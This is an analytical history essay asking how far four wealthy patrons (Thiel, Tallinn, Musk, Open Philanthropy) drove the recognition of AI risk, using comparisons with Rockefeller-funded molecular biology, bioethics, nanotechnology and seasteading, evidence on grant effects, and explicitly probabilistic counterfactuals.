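Other causes and young research fields with rich donors offer a comparison for AI risk, since nobody can rerun the years from 2000 to 2017 without Thiel or Tallinn. If causes with such donors usually gained recognition, it is more likely that the four patrons made a difference to AI risk, unless donors are good at spotting causes that are about to succeed. If they seldom did, something other than money has to explain why AI risk did so well.

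### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

Historians have argued for decades about the Rockefeller Foundation's patronage of molecular biology, which explains living things by the structure and behaviour of molecules such as DNA. The foundation, built on an oil fortune, supported much of the field's early work. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with establishing the field "almost singlehandedly". The Roundtable is an association of donors, so its members would like this account to be true.

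The historian Robert Kohler (1976) studied the Rockefeller Foundation's archives for *The management of science*. Between 1913 and 1933 the Rockefeller charities spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences, nearly all of it on buildings and endowments, partly because the trustees were afraid of seeming to dictate to scientists. Warren Weaver, a physicist who took charge of the natural sciences in 1932, instead decided to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology and looked for people who could do it. A typical grant paid about $6,700 a year for three years, or roughly $120,000 a year in 2017 money. By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects, two more than FLI chose in 2015.

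Kohler points out that reformers in genetics, embryology and the study of hormones were already promoting the same programme as Weaver, so Weaver, like the patrons of AI risk, was funding an idea that other people had first. Kohler still thinks Weaver changed biochemistry. Weaver mostly passed over its established leaders and backed physicists, chemists and other outsiders. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists, many of them from his programme, knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, a machine that spins fast enough to separate large molecules.

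Weaver was more cautious about the programme's success than some of his admirers. In 1936 he told the trustees that a considerable part of the money had increased the amount of research without significantly changing its nature. He thought the programme's real success lay in work that would not have happened without it, which is the test of additionality. He named nine scientists as evidence, including Linus Pauling, who later worked out some of the basic structures of proteins, and Dorothy Wrinch, whose theory of protein structure turned out to be wrong.

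In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the idea that the Rockefeller Foundation had been central to molecular biology. García Deister (2011) summarises her argument in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. The foundation was one of the steadiest sources of money while biology was changing between 1930 and 1960, but that does not show it was important when molecular biology became a discipline in the 1960s. Its grants moved instruments and techniques from physics into biology, a process Abir-Am called the colonisation of biology. She accepted that this sped up the study of life at the molecular level, but thought the foundation's contribution to the new discipline was more apparent than real. By the 1960s governments had also replaced private foundations as the main funders of American biology.

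Edward Yoxen, Robert Olby, Ditta Bartels and John Fuerst each wrote a reply. Yoxen held that the foundation had selected the problems, methods and organisms to study, and thereby changed what biologists would accept as an explanation. Fuerst argued that biologists had taken their questions as well as their tools from physics. Abir-Am answered that Yoxen and Fuerst had confused the foundation's philosophy with its funding policy. Its officers may have believed that physics would one day explain life, but they did not necessarily award grants on that basis.

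The two sides disagreed partly about what would count as proof. Kohler looked at who received the grants and what skills their students had. Yoxen pointed to a change in biologists' standards. Abir-Am wanted evidence linking the grants to the discipline itself, with its own identity and standing. She did not accept that a grant had caused the discipline just because a recipient later became famous in it.

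Both sides could find support in the career of Max Perutz. The foundation began paying for his work on the structure of haemoglobin at Cambridge in 1939, when few others would have. From 1947 the Medical Research Council, a British government body, supported the unit he ran, where Francis Crick and James Watson were working when they found the structure of DNA in 1953. One can credit the foundation for keeping Perutz's research going, or the government for funding the unit when the discoveries came.

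García Deister also warns about hindsight. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how a bacterium switches on the genes it needs to digest lactose. Later historians described the control of genes as one of the fundamental problems the Rockefeller Foundation had set out to solve, which makes the discovery look as if the foundation had planned it. When Thiel made his gifts in 2006, the institute he was funding still hoped to build the AI, but it would be just as easy to misread those gifts as an investment in the recognition of AI risk.

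Most of this dispute is about what the foundation sped up and how much that mattered. Hardly anyone except donors now seems to claim that it created the field alone. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* claims only that foundations played a vital part in setting the stage. After more than forty years, and with full access to the archives, historians have reached a conclusion about molecular biology that roughly matches the middle of the three claims about AI risk.

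### Eight young fields

Open Philanthropy studied the growth of new fields because it was trying to build one. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) covers two medical fields (bioethics and geriatrics), two futurist ones (cryonics and molecular nanotechnology), and four political or social movements (neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, environmentalism and animal welfare). Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy and had previously run the Singularity Institute, so this was a funder's own research. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but describes his other case studies as quick and impressionistic.

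Muehlhauser mainly concludes that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and calls for proposals, often work. It is hard to tell how often, because he picked cases partly for their resemblance to AI risk in 2016 and partly because good histories of them existed, and people write more histories of fields that succeeded. One of his starting points was a published casebook of philanthropic successes. Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, which reviews that casebook, finds few cases where a foundation's strategy was especially clever, and suggests that the choice of subject matters most. If that is right, donors get good results largely by choosing subjects that are ready to grow.

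Bioethics looks most like a success of patronage. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the Hastings Center in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 per cent did by 1984. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million, spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s, probably played a major role in this change. If he means dollars of the time, that is between $50 million and $120 million in 2017 money, more than the whole field of AI risk had spent by then.

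Money was only one reason bioethics succeeded in the United States. Muehlhauser is persuaded by the historian Robert Baker's argument that the American Medical Association also contributed, by leaving ethics to each doctor's conscience for most of the twentieth century. When heart transplants and research scandals raised hard questions, judges and officials had no medical authority to ask, so they turned to the theologians and philosophers whom the foundations were supporting. British and Dutch doctors faced the same new technology, but their professional bodies had kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier authorities.

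Similarly, no academic field was responsible for AI risk, so the people at MIRI and FHI became the experts largely by default. A modest sum can have a large effect in such a situation. The European half of Baker's comparison makes patrons look less necessary, though, because British and Dutch doctors dealt with euthanasia and the rationing of dialysis without a new profession to advise them. If AI researchers had treated the dangers of AI as their own responsibility in 2000, the subject might have gained recognition with much less help from outsiders.

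Muehlhauser thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, but says it is hard to be sure. According to one history he cites, it is highly likely that the field would have been "stillborn" without private foundations and federal agencies. On that account, private donors deserve only part of the credit, because a public body, the National Endowment for the Humanities, was also among the early supporters.

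The conservative legal movement is more useful for judging the effect of money by itself, because similar donors funded a success and a failure at about the same time. Muehlhauser draws on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles. Law and economics, which studies laws by their effects on incentives, began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s. Between 1985 and 1989 conservative foundations gave it at least $4.45 million, or over $9 million in 2017 money. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended a training seminar in it. Conservatives had also paid for a network of public-interest law firms, which achieved little. The firms mostly reacted to cases that liberals had brought, and they depended on local businessmen, who dropped their principles whenever a state subsidy benefited them. In 1980 a report for one of the foundations explained what was wrong, and the donors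 moved their money to other organisations over the following years.

Money was plainly not enough for those first law firms. Law and economics had the advantage that discoveries were easy to make. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. AI risk may have been similar around 2015, when a simple model of a robot and an off switch was new enough to publish. The largest grants to law and economics also came when the field was already entering the mainstream, so they are better described as accelerating it than creating it.

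Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market ideas that began with a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938, had rich supporters for decades before the economic crises of the 1970s gave it an opportunity to spread. Muehlhauser suspects that its greatest advantage was that its policies benefited large companies and wealthy people, who were well placed to promote them. AI risk had less of this advantage, because donors who believed in it had reason to slow or restrict an industry in which several of them had invested.

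Environmentalism and animal advocacy grew mainly through large numbers of small donors. They are the best evidence in the study that a cause can win wide recognition without a few rich patrons. But wilderness and farm animals are easy for a charity to show to donors. The Singularity Institute was raising money to address a danger that nobody had yet seen, and in 2011 it had trouble raising $100,000 from small donors.

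### Nanotechnology, a neighbouring danger

Molecular nanotechnology was more closely related to AI risk than any of these. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed tiny "assemblers" that would build almost anything by placing atoms precisely. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves might escape and consume the living world, a disaster that became known as grey goo. He helped found the Foresight Institute that year, and Thiel reportedly met Yudkowsky at one of its events in 2005. The two causes therefore drew on the same small circle of Californian futurists, and nanotechnology began more than a decade earlier.

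Governments considered the danger early. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law that called for a study of the responsible development of nanotechnology and listed self-replicating machines among the topics to consider. This was almost 13 years before the White House report on AI discussed superintelligence. But in 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that such machines would be possible in the foreseeable future, and advised regulators to worry about the toxicity of very small particles. Drexler himself argued that year that useful nanotechnology would not need free-living, self-replicating machines. Concern about catastrophe faded, and Drexler later worked on AI at FHI.

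According to Muehlhauser, philanthropists largely sustained both nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing people in the hope that future medicine can revive them) through decades of slow growth. He suggests that supporters of the two fields made some of the same mistakes. They courted the public before doing much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in neighbouring fields, the chemists and the specialists in freezing living tissue, who then shut them out. By one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, the freezing specialists blocked cryonicists from joining their professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Drexler had little part in the large American programme that took the name nanotechnology, and most of its money went to ordinary chemistry and materials science.

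Much of this could describe the early Singularity Institute, which ran public conferences for years before it had a research programme and whose manner irritated AI researchers. AI risk still gained recognition, and from 2014 it had respected advocates within AI research, above all Russell. Nanotechnology never had such advocates among leading chemists. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, publicly argued against Drexler that assemblers were impossible.

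The more important difference was probably the technology. Muehlhauser allows that doubts about whether assemblers could work may fully explain nanotechnology's slow growth. Nobody built an assembler, whereas by 2016 AI programs could recognise images and beat champions at Go. Warnings about a machine become easier to believe as the machine improves, and donors to either cause had little control over that improvement. The comparison suggests that with the same patrons but no progress in deep learning, AI risk might have remained about as marginal as grey goo.

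### Seasteading and life extension

Thiel supported several unusual causes in the same years, and to two of them he committed sums comparable to the roughly $1.6 million that MIRI credits to his foundation. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million for research into reversing ageing, through a charity that Aubrey de Grey had co-founded. He offered $500,000 at once and up to $3 million to match other gifts. In 2008 he gave $500,000 to start the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating settlements outside the control of existing governments. The press reported his total for seasteading as $1.25 million by 2011, and later as about $1.7 million.

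Seasteading achieved very little. Its founder, Patri Friedman, was a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman and knew how to get attention, and newspapers around the world covered the idea. In January 2017 the government of French Polynesia signed an agreement to explore a floating settlement, but it let the plan lapse the next year after local opposition. By then Thiel had said that such settlements were not quite feasible from an engineering point of view. In 2019 a couple without Thiel's backing lived briefly in a floating cabin off Thailand, until the Thai navy removed it.

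Research on ageing did much better, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to Thiel. In 2005, 28 scientists published a joint statement dismissing de Grey's programme as too far from reality to deserve serious debate. In 2011 a team at the Mayo Clinic delayed some signs of ageing in specially bred mice by removing worn-out cells, a kind of repair de Grey had proposed. Google started a company to study ageing in 2013, and another company, Altos Labs, began in 2022 with $3 billion. But the American government had run an institute for research on ageing since 1974, and many of the scientists who made the subject fashionable wanted nothing to do with de Grey.

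Thiel put roughly similar amounts into three fringe ideas within a few years. One failed, and the other two became far more respectable, in both cases after large companies and mainstream scientists took an interest. Thiel's fame and his willingness to be laughed at were the same for all three, so they can't explain the difference. One advantage of this comparison over Muehlhauser's is that Thiel picked the causes before anybody knew how they would turn out.

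Seasteading, however, was harder to achieve than recognition of a risk. A floating town has to stay afloat and find a government that will leave it alone, while a warning succeeds once enough people believe it. Seasteading also never gained a second major patron comparable to Tallinn, possibly because investors looked at the cost and engineering and decided against it. If so, the lack of money was a result of the idea's weakness, not the reason it failed.

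### What it costs to redirect a scientist

All of these cases involve fields, which change for many reasons at once. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, has instead measured how far a grant moves an individual scientist towards a topic the funder has chosen. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) describes a study of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Besides supporting projects that scientists propose, the NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites applications.

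Myers measured what the grants changed by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of the budgets available. At the NIH, panels of experts in a branch of science score applications, but institutes devoted to particular diseases fund them. Two proposals with the same score from the same panel can therefore have different results if one institute is short of money that year. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

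Myers then estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. He measured how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to each call for proposals, and looked at who applied and how much money was on offer. If scientists apply for a distant topic only when the sum is large, one can infer how much the change costs them. He estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to make a 30 per cent change, which is more than any common NIH grant. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), instead reports that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a difference Myers considers small in practice, takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

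The average research award in FLI's 2015 competition was about $150,000, less than 4% of $4 million. If computer scientists were like the NIH's applicants, awards of that size could not have moved many of them far from their existing research. That fits Open Philanthropy's worry about relabelled research and Weaver's admission in 1936 that much of his money had paid for the same kind of work as before. It is also a reason to expect that the competition's direct effects had worn off by about 2020, when safety papers were still rare at major AI conferences.

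The figure does not apply neatly to AI research, though. A biomedical scientist may have equipment, animals and trained staff suited to one kind of question, whereas someone who writes proofs or programs can start on a new problem the following week. Myers also says that changes of 30 per cent are common in his data, though hardly any grant is large enough to pay for one at his estimated price. Presumably scientists often move because a new question interests them or they have tired of the old one, and Dietterich or Russell may have needed no other inducement.

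Funders can also avoid the cost of redirecting established scientists by paying people who have not yet chosen a subject. Weaver's programme had its clearest effect on a new generation of biochemists, and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI was set up to train students. Thiel's and Tallinn's gifts to the Singularity Institute mostly paid people who already wanted to work on AI and had no academic career to give up. Myers's estimate has little bearing on money spent in these ways, and counts most strongly against the idea that Musk's $10 million changed professors' minds.

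In the published version of *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) adds that targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists. For a field trying to become respectable, attracting these scientists could matter as much as changing what they work on. A well-known professor who shifts direction only slightly still brings a reputation and students who may shift further.

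### Whether money is enough, or needed

Cryonics, seasteading and the first conservative law firms all had wealthy patrons for years and won little, so such patrons are not sufficient for success. It is less clear whether they are necessary. Environmentalism did not depend on a small group of rich patrons, but it still needed money, and none of these cases is a technical, speculative danger that became a research field on small donations alone. In bioethics, law and economics, and molecular biology, private money arrived early or at a convenient moment and probably saved years. Each field also benefited from something donors had not paid for, such as doctors' failure to do the job themselves, a supply of easy discoveries, or new instruments from physics.

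These cases can't give a reliable success rate, because Muehlhauser chose most of them by hand and the others are included because historians disagreed about them or because they involved Thiel. A proper estimate would need a list of causes that rich people backed in, say, 1990, compiled without regard to what happened next. Most of those causes would probably be forgotten now, so patronage would appear less effective. The estimate would also need causes that had devoted advocates but no patron. These are even harder to find, since small groups without funds leave few records.

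The cases also differ in much more than funding. Nanotechnology and AI risk shared a social circle, an era and a style of argument, but they are a poor match because AI improved while molecular assemblers did not. Bioethics had court cases to respond to, and neoliberalism had the backing of big business interests. With eight or ten cases and at least as many differences between them, one can explain any outcome by picking the right difference. A different choice of cases could also make patrons look much more or less important.

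## How the concern might have developed without each patron

No other cause is similar enough to AI risk to settle what the patrons did for it, so the alternative is to imagine the history of AI risk with one donor missing. This is easy to do badly, because people tend to assume either that the field would have been empty or that another donor would soon have given the same amount, depending on whether they already think the patrons mattered.

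### How to remove a donor

A disciplined counterfactual changes as little as possible. Everything before the patron's first gift stays the same, and any later change needs a reason. Without Thiel's patronage, he gives the Singularity Institute nothing and never joins its board of advisers, but he still has his PayPal fortune and still invests in companies. Without Musk's patronage, Musk still tells CNBC that AI may be dangerous, because he could have said so without giving anyone money.

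The next step is to ask who would have replaced the missing donor. A plausible substitute is a particular person or organisation that already knew about AI risk, had money to spare at the time, and would have been interested without that donor. Open Philanthropy may not meet the last condition, though it looks like an obvious replacement for the others. Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog in 2010 that he knew of the issue only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and talking to Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president. If the institute had closed in 2007, Karnofsky might never have looked into AI risk.

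Removing donors one at a time can also mislead. Suppose a conference costs $20,000 and two donors each give $20,000. If only one donor is removed, the conference still goes ahead, so each seems to have made no difference, even though it would not happen if both were removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where two causes are present and each would have been enough on its own. A donor can also seem unnecessary because another would have paid if the first had backed out.

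In 2006, a commenter called Kip replied to *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a Fight Aging! blog post about the first Summit. Kip did not vote, because even the closest presidential elections had been overdetermined by far more than one vote, and did nothing about superintelligent machines for the same reason. Kip added that it would be different for Bill Gates. A single small donor rarely decides anything, but the small donors to the Singularity Institute may have mattered a great deal as a group, as voters do in an election. The same could be true of the four patrons, so this section needs to consider what would have happened without all four, as well as without each one.

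Without a particular donor, people might have recognised AI risk at a different time, said different things about it, or built different institutions. The dates in the table are for when AI researchers would have recognised the risk, relative to the open letter of January 2015. The percentages are degrees of confidence based on informed guesses, and 50 per cent means a judgement is as likely to be wrong as right.

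| Removed | Date of recognition | Vocabulary and emphasis | Institutions at the end of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Less than a year later (60%) | Almost the same (75%) | Singularity Institute smaller but still open (70%) |
| Tallinn | One to two years later (55%) | Less about losing control of AI, more about reliability (60%) | CSER absent or mainly concerned with other dangers (75%) |
| Musk | Less than a year later (65%) | Almost the same (80%) | OpenAI absent or much smaller (55%) |
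| Open Philanthropy | No later (90%) | Almost the same (85%) | Berkeley centre absent or much smaller (75%) |
| All four | Two to five years later (60%) | Mostly reliability, privacy and misuse (75%) | FHI and Stanford's hundred-year study, with few others (70%) |

### Without Thiel

The Singularity Institute was already five years old when Thiel made his first offer. According to Timelines Wiki, it had by then appointed an executive director and an advocacy director, recruited volunteers, moved to California and sponsored two transhumanist conferences. The Atkinses and some small donors had apparently paid for all of this. Without Thiel, it would most likely have carried on in much the same way, with Yudkowsky, a director and very little money.

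Some other donors would have helped. Zahra and Cartmell gave almost $200,000 between them in 2007, and MIRI now credits 18 individuals other than Tallinn with $100,000 or more. Those 18 show that the institute's appeal did not depend on one billionaire's unusual taste, though many of them arrived too late to have rescued the institute in its first decade.

The institute needed money more in 2006 than it did in 2010. About two months after Thiel's matching campaign ended, the institute's executive director, Tyler Emerson, complained in the comments on the Fight Aging! post of a lack of funding and of exceptional people working on Friendly AI. In 2012, Yudkowsky said the institute had survived bad management only because it had enough funding. This is probably the strongest published judgement in Thiel's favour, though Yudkowsky did not say whose funding he meant.

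Recognition of AI risk would not have suffered if the institute had skipped some of the projects it added after Thiel's first gifts. In 2008, for example, it helped start OpenCog, a project to build a general AI, and 11 interns worked on it that summer with Google's support. Losing the visiting fellows programme of 2009 would have mattered more, because the institute found several of its later researchers through it. But many of the fellows had first come across the institute on LessWrong, which cost little to run, so they might have come to the institute anyway.

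The first Summit probably depended on Thiel less than most accounts suggest. Emerson emailed Fight Aging! to say that it was a Stanford event, organised by the university's Symbolic Systems Program. The Singularity Institute was one of three co-sponsors, along with Kurzweil's website and a Stanford transhumanist group. Emerson had a reason to play up Stanford's part, since it made the event sound more respectable. Even so, Kurzweil had published a popular book on the singularity the year before, and a university programme with a famous speaker can fill a hall without a venture capitalist's help. The second Summit may have depended on him more, because it ran for two days and the institute did not begin charging for the event until the following year.

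Thiel's reputation was harder to replace than his money. According to the blog post, his support carried enormous weight with rich people. Emerson replied that Yudkowsky's work had helped to attract Thiel. If so, it could have attracted somebody else, as it later attracted Tallinn. In the worst case for recognition, Yudkowsky has to take an ordinary job in 2006 and never finishes the essays that Tallinn read. That possibility is the main reason why confidence in a short delay is only 60 per cent. The vocabulary depended less on Thiel, because "Friendly AI" and Bostrom's paperclip example were in print before he gave anything.

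### Without Tallinn

Without Tallinn, Cambridge would probably not have had a centre concerned with AI risk in 2012. Huw Price, the philosopher who founded CSER with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees, has written that it grew out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen, when Tallinn told him that in pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Rees had published a book about threats to civilisation in 2003, so Cambridge might well have set up a centre for catastrophic risks anyway, but that centre would have had less reason to make AI a high priority.

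The Future of Life Institute (FLI) might have existed without Tallinn. It launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2014, according to its *Our history*, and Max Tegmark, one of its founders, was a professor there. Another founder, Victoria Krakovna, coordinated its volunteers, by FLI's account. In an early description of itself, FLI thanked both Tallinn and Matt Wage, a trader who gave away much of his pay, for seed funding. Without Tallinn, it would still have had a well-known professor, volunteers and a second donor, which was enough for talks at MIT but not for the Puerto Rico conference.

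The effect on dates therefore depends mostly on how long AI researchers would have taken to make a public statement without that conference. They were already becoming more worried for their own reasons. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had co-chaired the 2008 panel on the long-term future of AI, describes the change in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for AI researchers. He writes that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Older techniques for planning and reasoning had assumed that information about the world would be available. Once machines could perceive, researchers could use all those techniques, and progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

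Selman's explanation is the best evidence from a participant that the patrons did not cause the change of mind, because he gives technical progress as the main reason and mentions no donors. But it is one researcher's impression, not a survey, and it reached the public through slides hosted by FLI, which Tallinn helped to start.

If so many researchers had changed their minds by about 2014, some of them would probably have said so in a joint statement by 2016. The statement would have been different, though, with nobody from MIRI or FHI present. Selman noted in his slides that researchers who expected human-level AI did not agree on what to do about it. Without the conference, anyone drafting a statement would have had more reason to stick to what everyone accepted, such as testing and reliability.

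### Without Musk

FLI calls its 2015 competition the world's first peer-reviewed grant programme for safe and beneficial AI. If Musk had not paid for it, few others could have run a similar competition soon. NSF offered no new money in its letter that August, and the Leverhulme Trust was funding a single centre. Companies were hiring their own researchers and had little reason to pay professors.

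Open Philanthropy is the only strong candidate to have run an open grant competition in Musk's place. It was already investigating AI risk, and without his pledge it would have had a clearer gap in funding to fill. However, it liked to choose its grantees itself, and its largest early grants went to people it already knew. It eventually held an open call, and in 2018 it named its first AI fellows, a small group of doctoral students. Without Musk, an open competition of some kind by the end of 2018 therefore seems about 70 per cent likely, though perhaps a smaller one, aimed at students. Most of the additional projects his money paid for would have started two or three years later, and some would never have started.

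Tegmark has endorsed a larger claim. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, the interviewer suggested that the Puerto Rico conference had led to Musk's $10 million and that other institutions had followed. Tegmark said yes and moved on to what FLI had wanted to do next. As the head of FLI, he had little reason to dispute the compliment. "Followed" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the institutions were following Musk's example or only that they acted after him. Open Philanthropy did act after Musk's pledge, but it was already interested in AI risk before then.

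There is little reason to think that researchers would have recognized the risk much later without Musk's gift, because the open letter and his own warnings came before it. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had the impression that press articles about AI risk had become more accurate and more sympathetic, but it did not know how much the competition had contributed.

Without Musk, the biggest institutional loss would have been OpenAI. He gave at most about a third of what it raised from donors as a non-profit. But in emails that OpenAI later published, he urged the other founders to announce a commitment of $1 billion and offered to cover whatever nobody else provided. An offer like that helps a new laboratory recruit people who could earn very high salaries at Google. Sam Altman might have found another backer, since he was already well connected and worried about AI himself. OpenAI would have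 had roughly an even chance of existing in a recognisable form.

### Without Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy made its first grant for AI risk too late to affect the recognition the problem gained in 2014 and early 2015, and its later grants had at most two years to produce results before the end of 2017.

Without Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Human-Compatible AI would not have been founded in 2016, or would have been much smaller. Russell would still have had his award from FLI and might have had the Leverhulme Trust's support, which would have paid for a few students. MIRI would have lost $500,000 and the approval of a careful funder. In 2017 it would have lost a much larger grant, but people who had made money from cryptocurrency were giving it more than it could spend that year. OpenAI would not have had Karnofsky on its board or a $30 million grant, though it could probably have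 managed without the money.

Research on AI policy would have suffered more, because the grants to Yale and the University of California, Los Angeles, supported a subject that had few other funders. But governments would soon have wanted advice anyway.

Public money could have replaced part of the Berkeley grant, but probably not quickly. After seeing Russell's part in the NSF's 2015 letter, Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence than it had expected over what the NSF and DARPA asked researchers to study. A professor with that influence might be able to pay for students without a philanthropist. But changing the wording of a funding call is much easier than getting several million dollars for a new centre.

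### How Horvitz and Russell came to the question

Without any of the four patrons, the development of the concern would have depended mostly on researchers who would have worried about AI anyway. Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell are the two best candidates, if they became concerned independently of the groups the patrons funded.

Horvitz drew on old sources. The 2008 panel's official charge, published by AAAI, the American society for AI research, was to consider concerns about losing human control of AI. It cited I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge on the subject. John Markoff, who reported on the panel for the New York Times, had learned about Good's 1965 paper from Horvitz, as he says in the comments on *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), a blog post about his article.

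The futurists did have some effect on the panel, however. In the interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) say that some members saw the panel as taking place amid a sense of urgency among non-experts, citing Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same name. Kurzweil did not need Thiel's money to write his bestseller. The Summits were spreading similar ideas, but it is about 90 per cent likely that Horvitz would have convened a similar panel if Thiel had never supported the institute.

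Horvitz's group, though, mostly had other concerns. Its members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and were sceptical that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. Some of them suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. They did want research on how to verify what complex systems would do. They also wanted work on privacy, on programs that could explain their reasoning, on criminals and hostile governments using AI to write better malware, and on who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake. Tom Mitchell, one of the members, told Markoff that he had arrived very optimistic, but that the meeting made him want to speak out more, especially about the vast amounts of data that companies and others collected on people's lives.

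Horvitz took the same broad approach to his hundred-year study. In *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), he traces the study to the panel and says he proposed it to Stanford early in 2014. The university accepted in June, before Bostrom's book came out, so the book's success cannot have prompted the study. Loss of control is one of 18 possible subjects he lists. He writes that anxieties about it "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and that being slow to put useful AI to work would probably do more harm than the things some people feared.

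The study's first report, in 2016, found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. In *Defining Intelligence*, an Edge interview from about that time, Russell said that the report basically denied that human-level AI was possible, and that if this was the official position of AI researchers, they should all resign. He was a hostile reader, but the report suggests where Horvitz's approach led when nobody from FHI or MIRI was helping to set the agenda.

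Russell told Edge that he was already asking what would happen if AI succeeded in 1994, when he was finishing his textbook. He could see that machines cleverer than people would raise a problem of control, much as a gorilla might regret that its ancestors had produced humans. He traced the idea through Turing, Good, Wiener and Marvin Minsky, who had pointed out that a machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might take over the planet to do it. He named none of the patrons' groups. In slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute, he also quotes Good and asks the audience to imagine an email from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years.

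It is harder to say when the question became urgent to Russell. He told Edge that in 1994 he did not understand well why people would fail to control AI. A TIME profile dates his preoccupation with the question to roughly the early 2010s, nearly 20 years after the textbook first appeared. By then Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had spent years explaining why control might fail, and the textbook had cited Yudkowsky. Russell could have worked it out from Wiener's 1960 paper, which he found inspiring, but given the timing, the newer writers may have influenced him.

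*AI and Uncertainty* describes how Stuart Russell's own technical approach began. On a winter evening in 2014, he was riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* when he thought that AI ought to support moments like that one, which meant doing something other than giving a machine an objective. The evening came before Bostrom's book if it was in January or February, or after it if it was in December. Either way, Russell was on sabbatical from a university post, and no patron was paying him to think about the problem.

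The patrons did give Russell an audience. He joined CSER as an expert on AI in 2014, and CSER hosted his public lecture, which Krakovna (2015) recommended to FLI's readers in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*. He might have lectured at Berkeley instead, where he already had a prominent platform. Without any of the four patrons, it seems about 80 per cent likely that he would have been warning in public about losing control of AI by the end of 2015.

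### Without any of the four

Several of the most likely substitutes for a missing patron were other patrons. Tallinn could have rescued the Singularity Institute if Thiel had not supported it, and Open Philanthropy could have replaced Musk. If all four had been absent, those substitutes would have been missing too, so the combined effect on institutions would have been larger than the sum of the separate effects.

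The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) would have survived, at least for a while. The *FHI Final Report* says that the institute began in 2005 for an initial period of only three years. Oxford kept it going without the four patrons. Bostrom would very probably still have published *Superintelligence*, and he might also have won his European grant in 2015. DeepMind's founders would still have been worried about AI and would have employed a few people to work on safety. The Singularity Institute would have been much smaller and could easily have closed after the theft of 2009.

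Press coverage would have changed least, since the public warnings of 2014 did not depend on grants. There would have been no research competition and no centre at Berkeley, and the public letter would have come later. Russell, a handful of students and the safety researchers at DeepMind could have built a small technical field on university salaries and public grants. The field might have reached its actual 2015 standing between 2017 and 2020. This estimate relies heavily on deep learning, which was progressing independently of gifts to AI risk.

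Without the patrons, the emphasis of the concern would probably have changed more than its date. Horvitz's subjects of reliability, privacy and misuse had support from inside the field, as did concern about autonomous weapons. Belfield begins his history of activism by AI researchers with the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in early 2013, and governments agreed later that year to discuss such weapons at the United Nations. According to TIME, Russell began campaigning against them after Human Rights Watch emailed him in 2013. In July 2015, FLI published a letter on the subject that 4,500 AI and robotics researchers have signed. The campaign was therefore not entirely independent of the patrons, but it had begun before FLI existed.

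By contrast, the language of superintelligence and extinction depended on fewer people, most of them at FHI and MIRI. Some of it had reached AI researchers. In 2011 Tallinn told Karnofsky and his own readers that Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, had urged AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky even if they found it annoying to admit he was right. Selman lists "Friendly AI by design" as a possible safeguard in his slides and credits it to Russell. Yudkowsky's term had evidently spread so far that one leading researcher could credit it to another. Without the patrons, researchers might have worked on many of the same technical problems under the name of verification, but said much less about human extinction.

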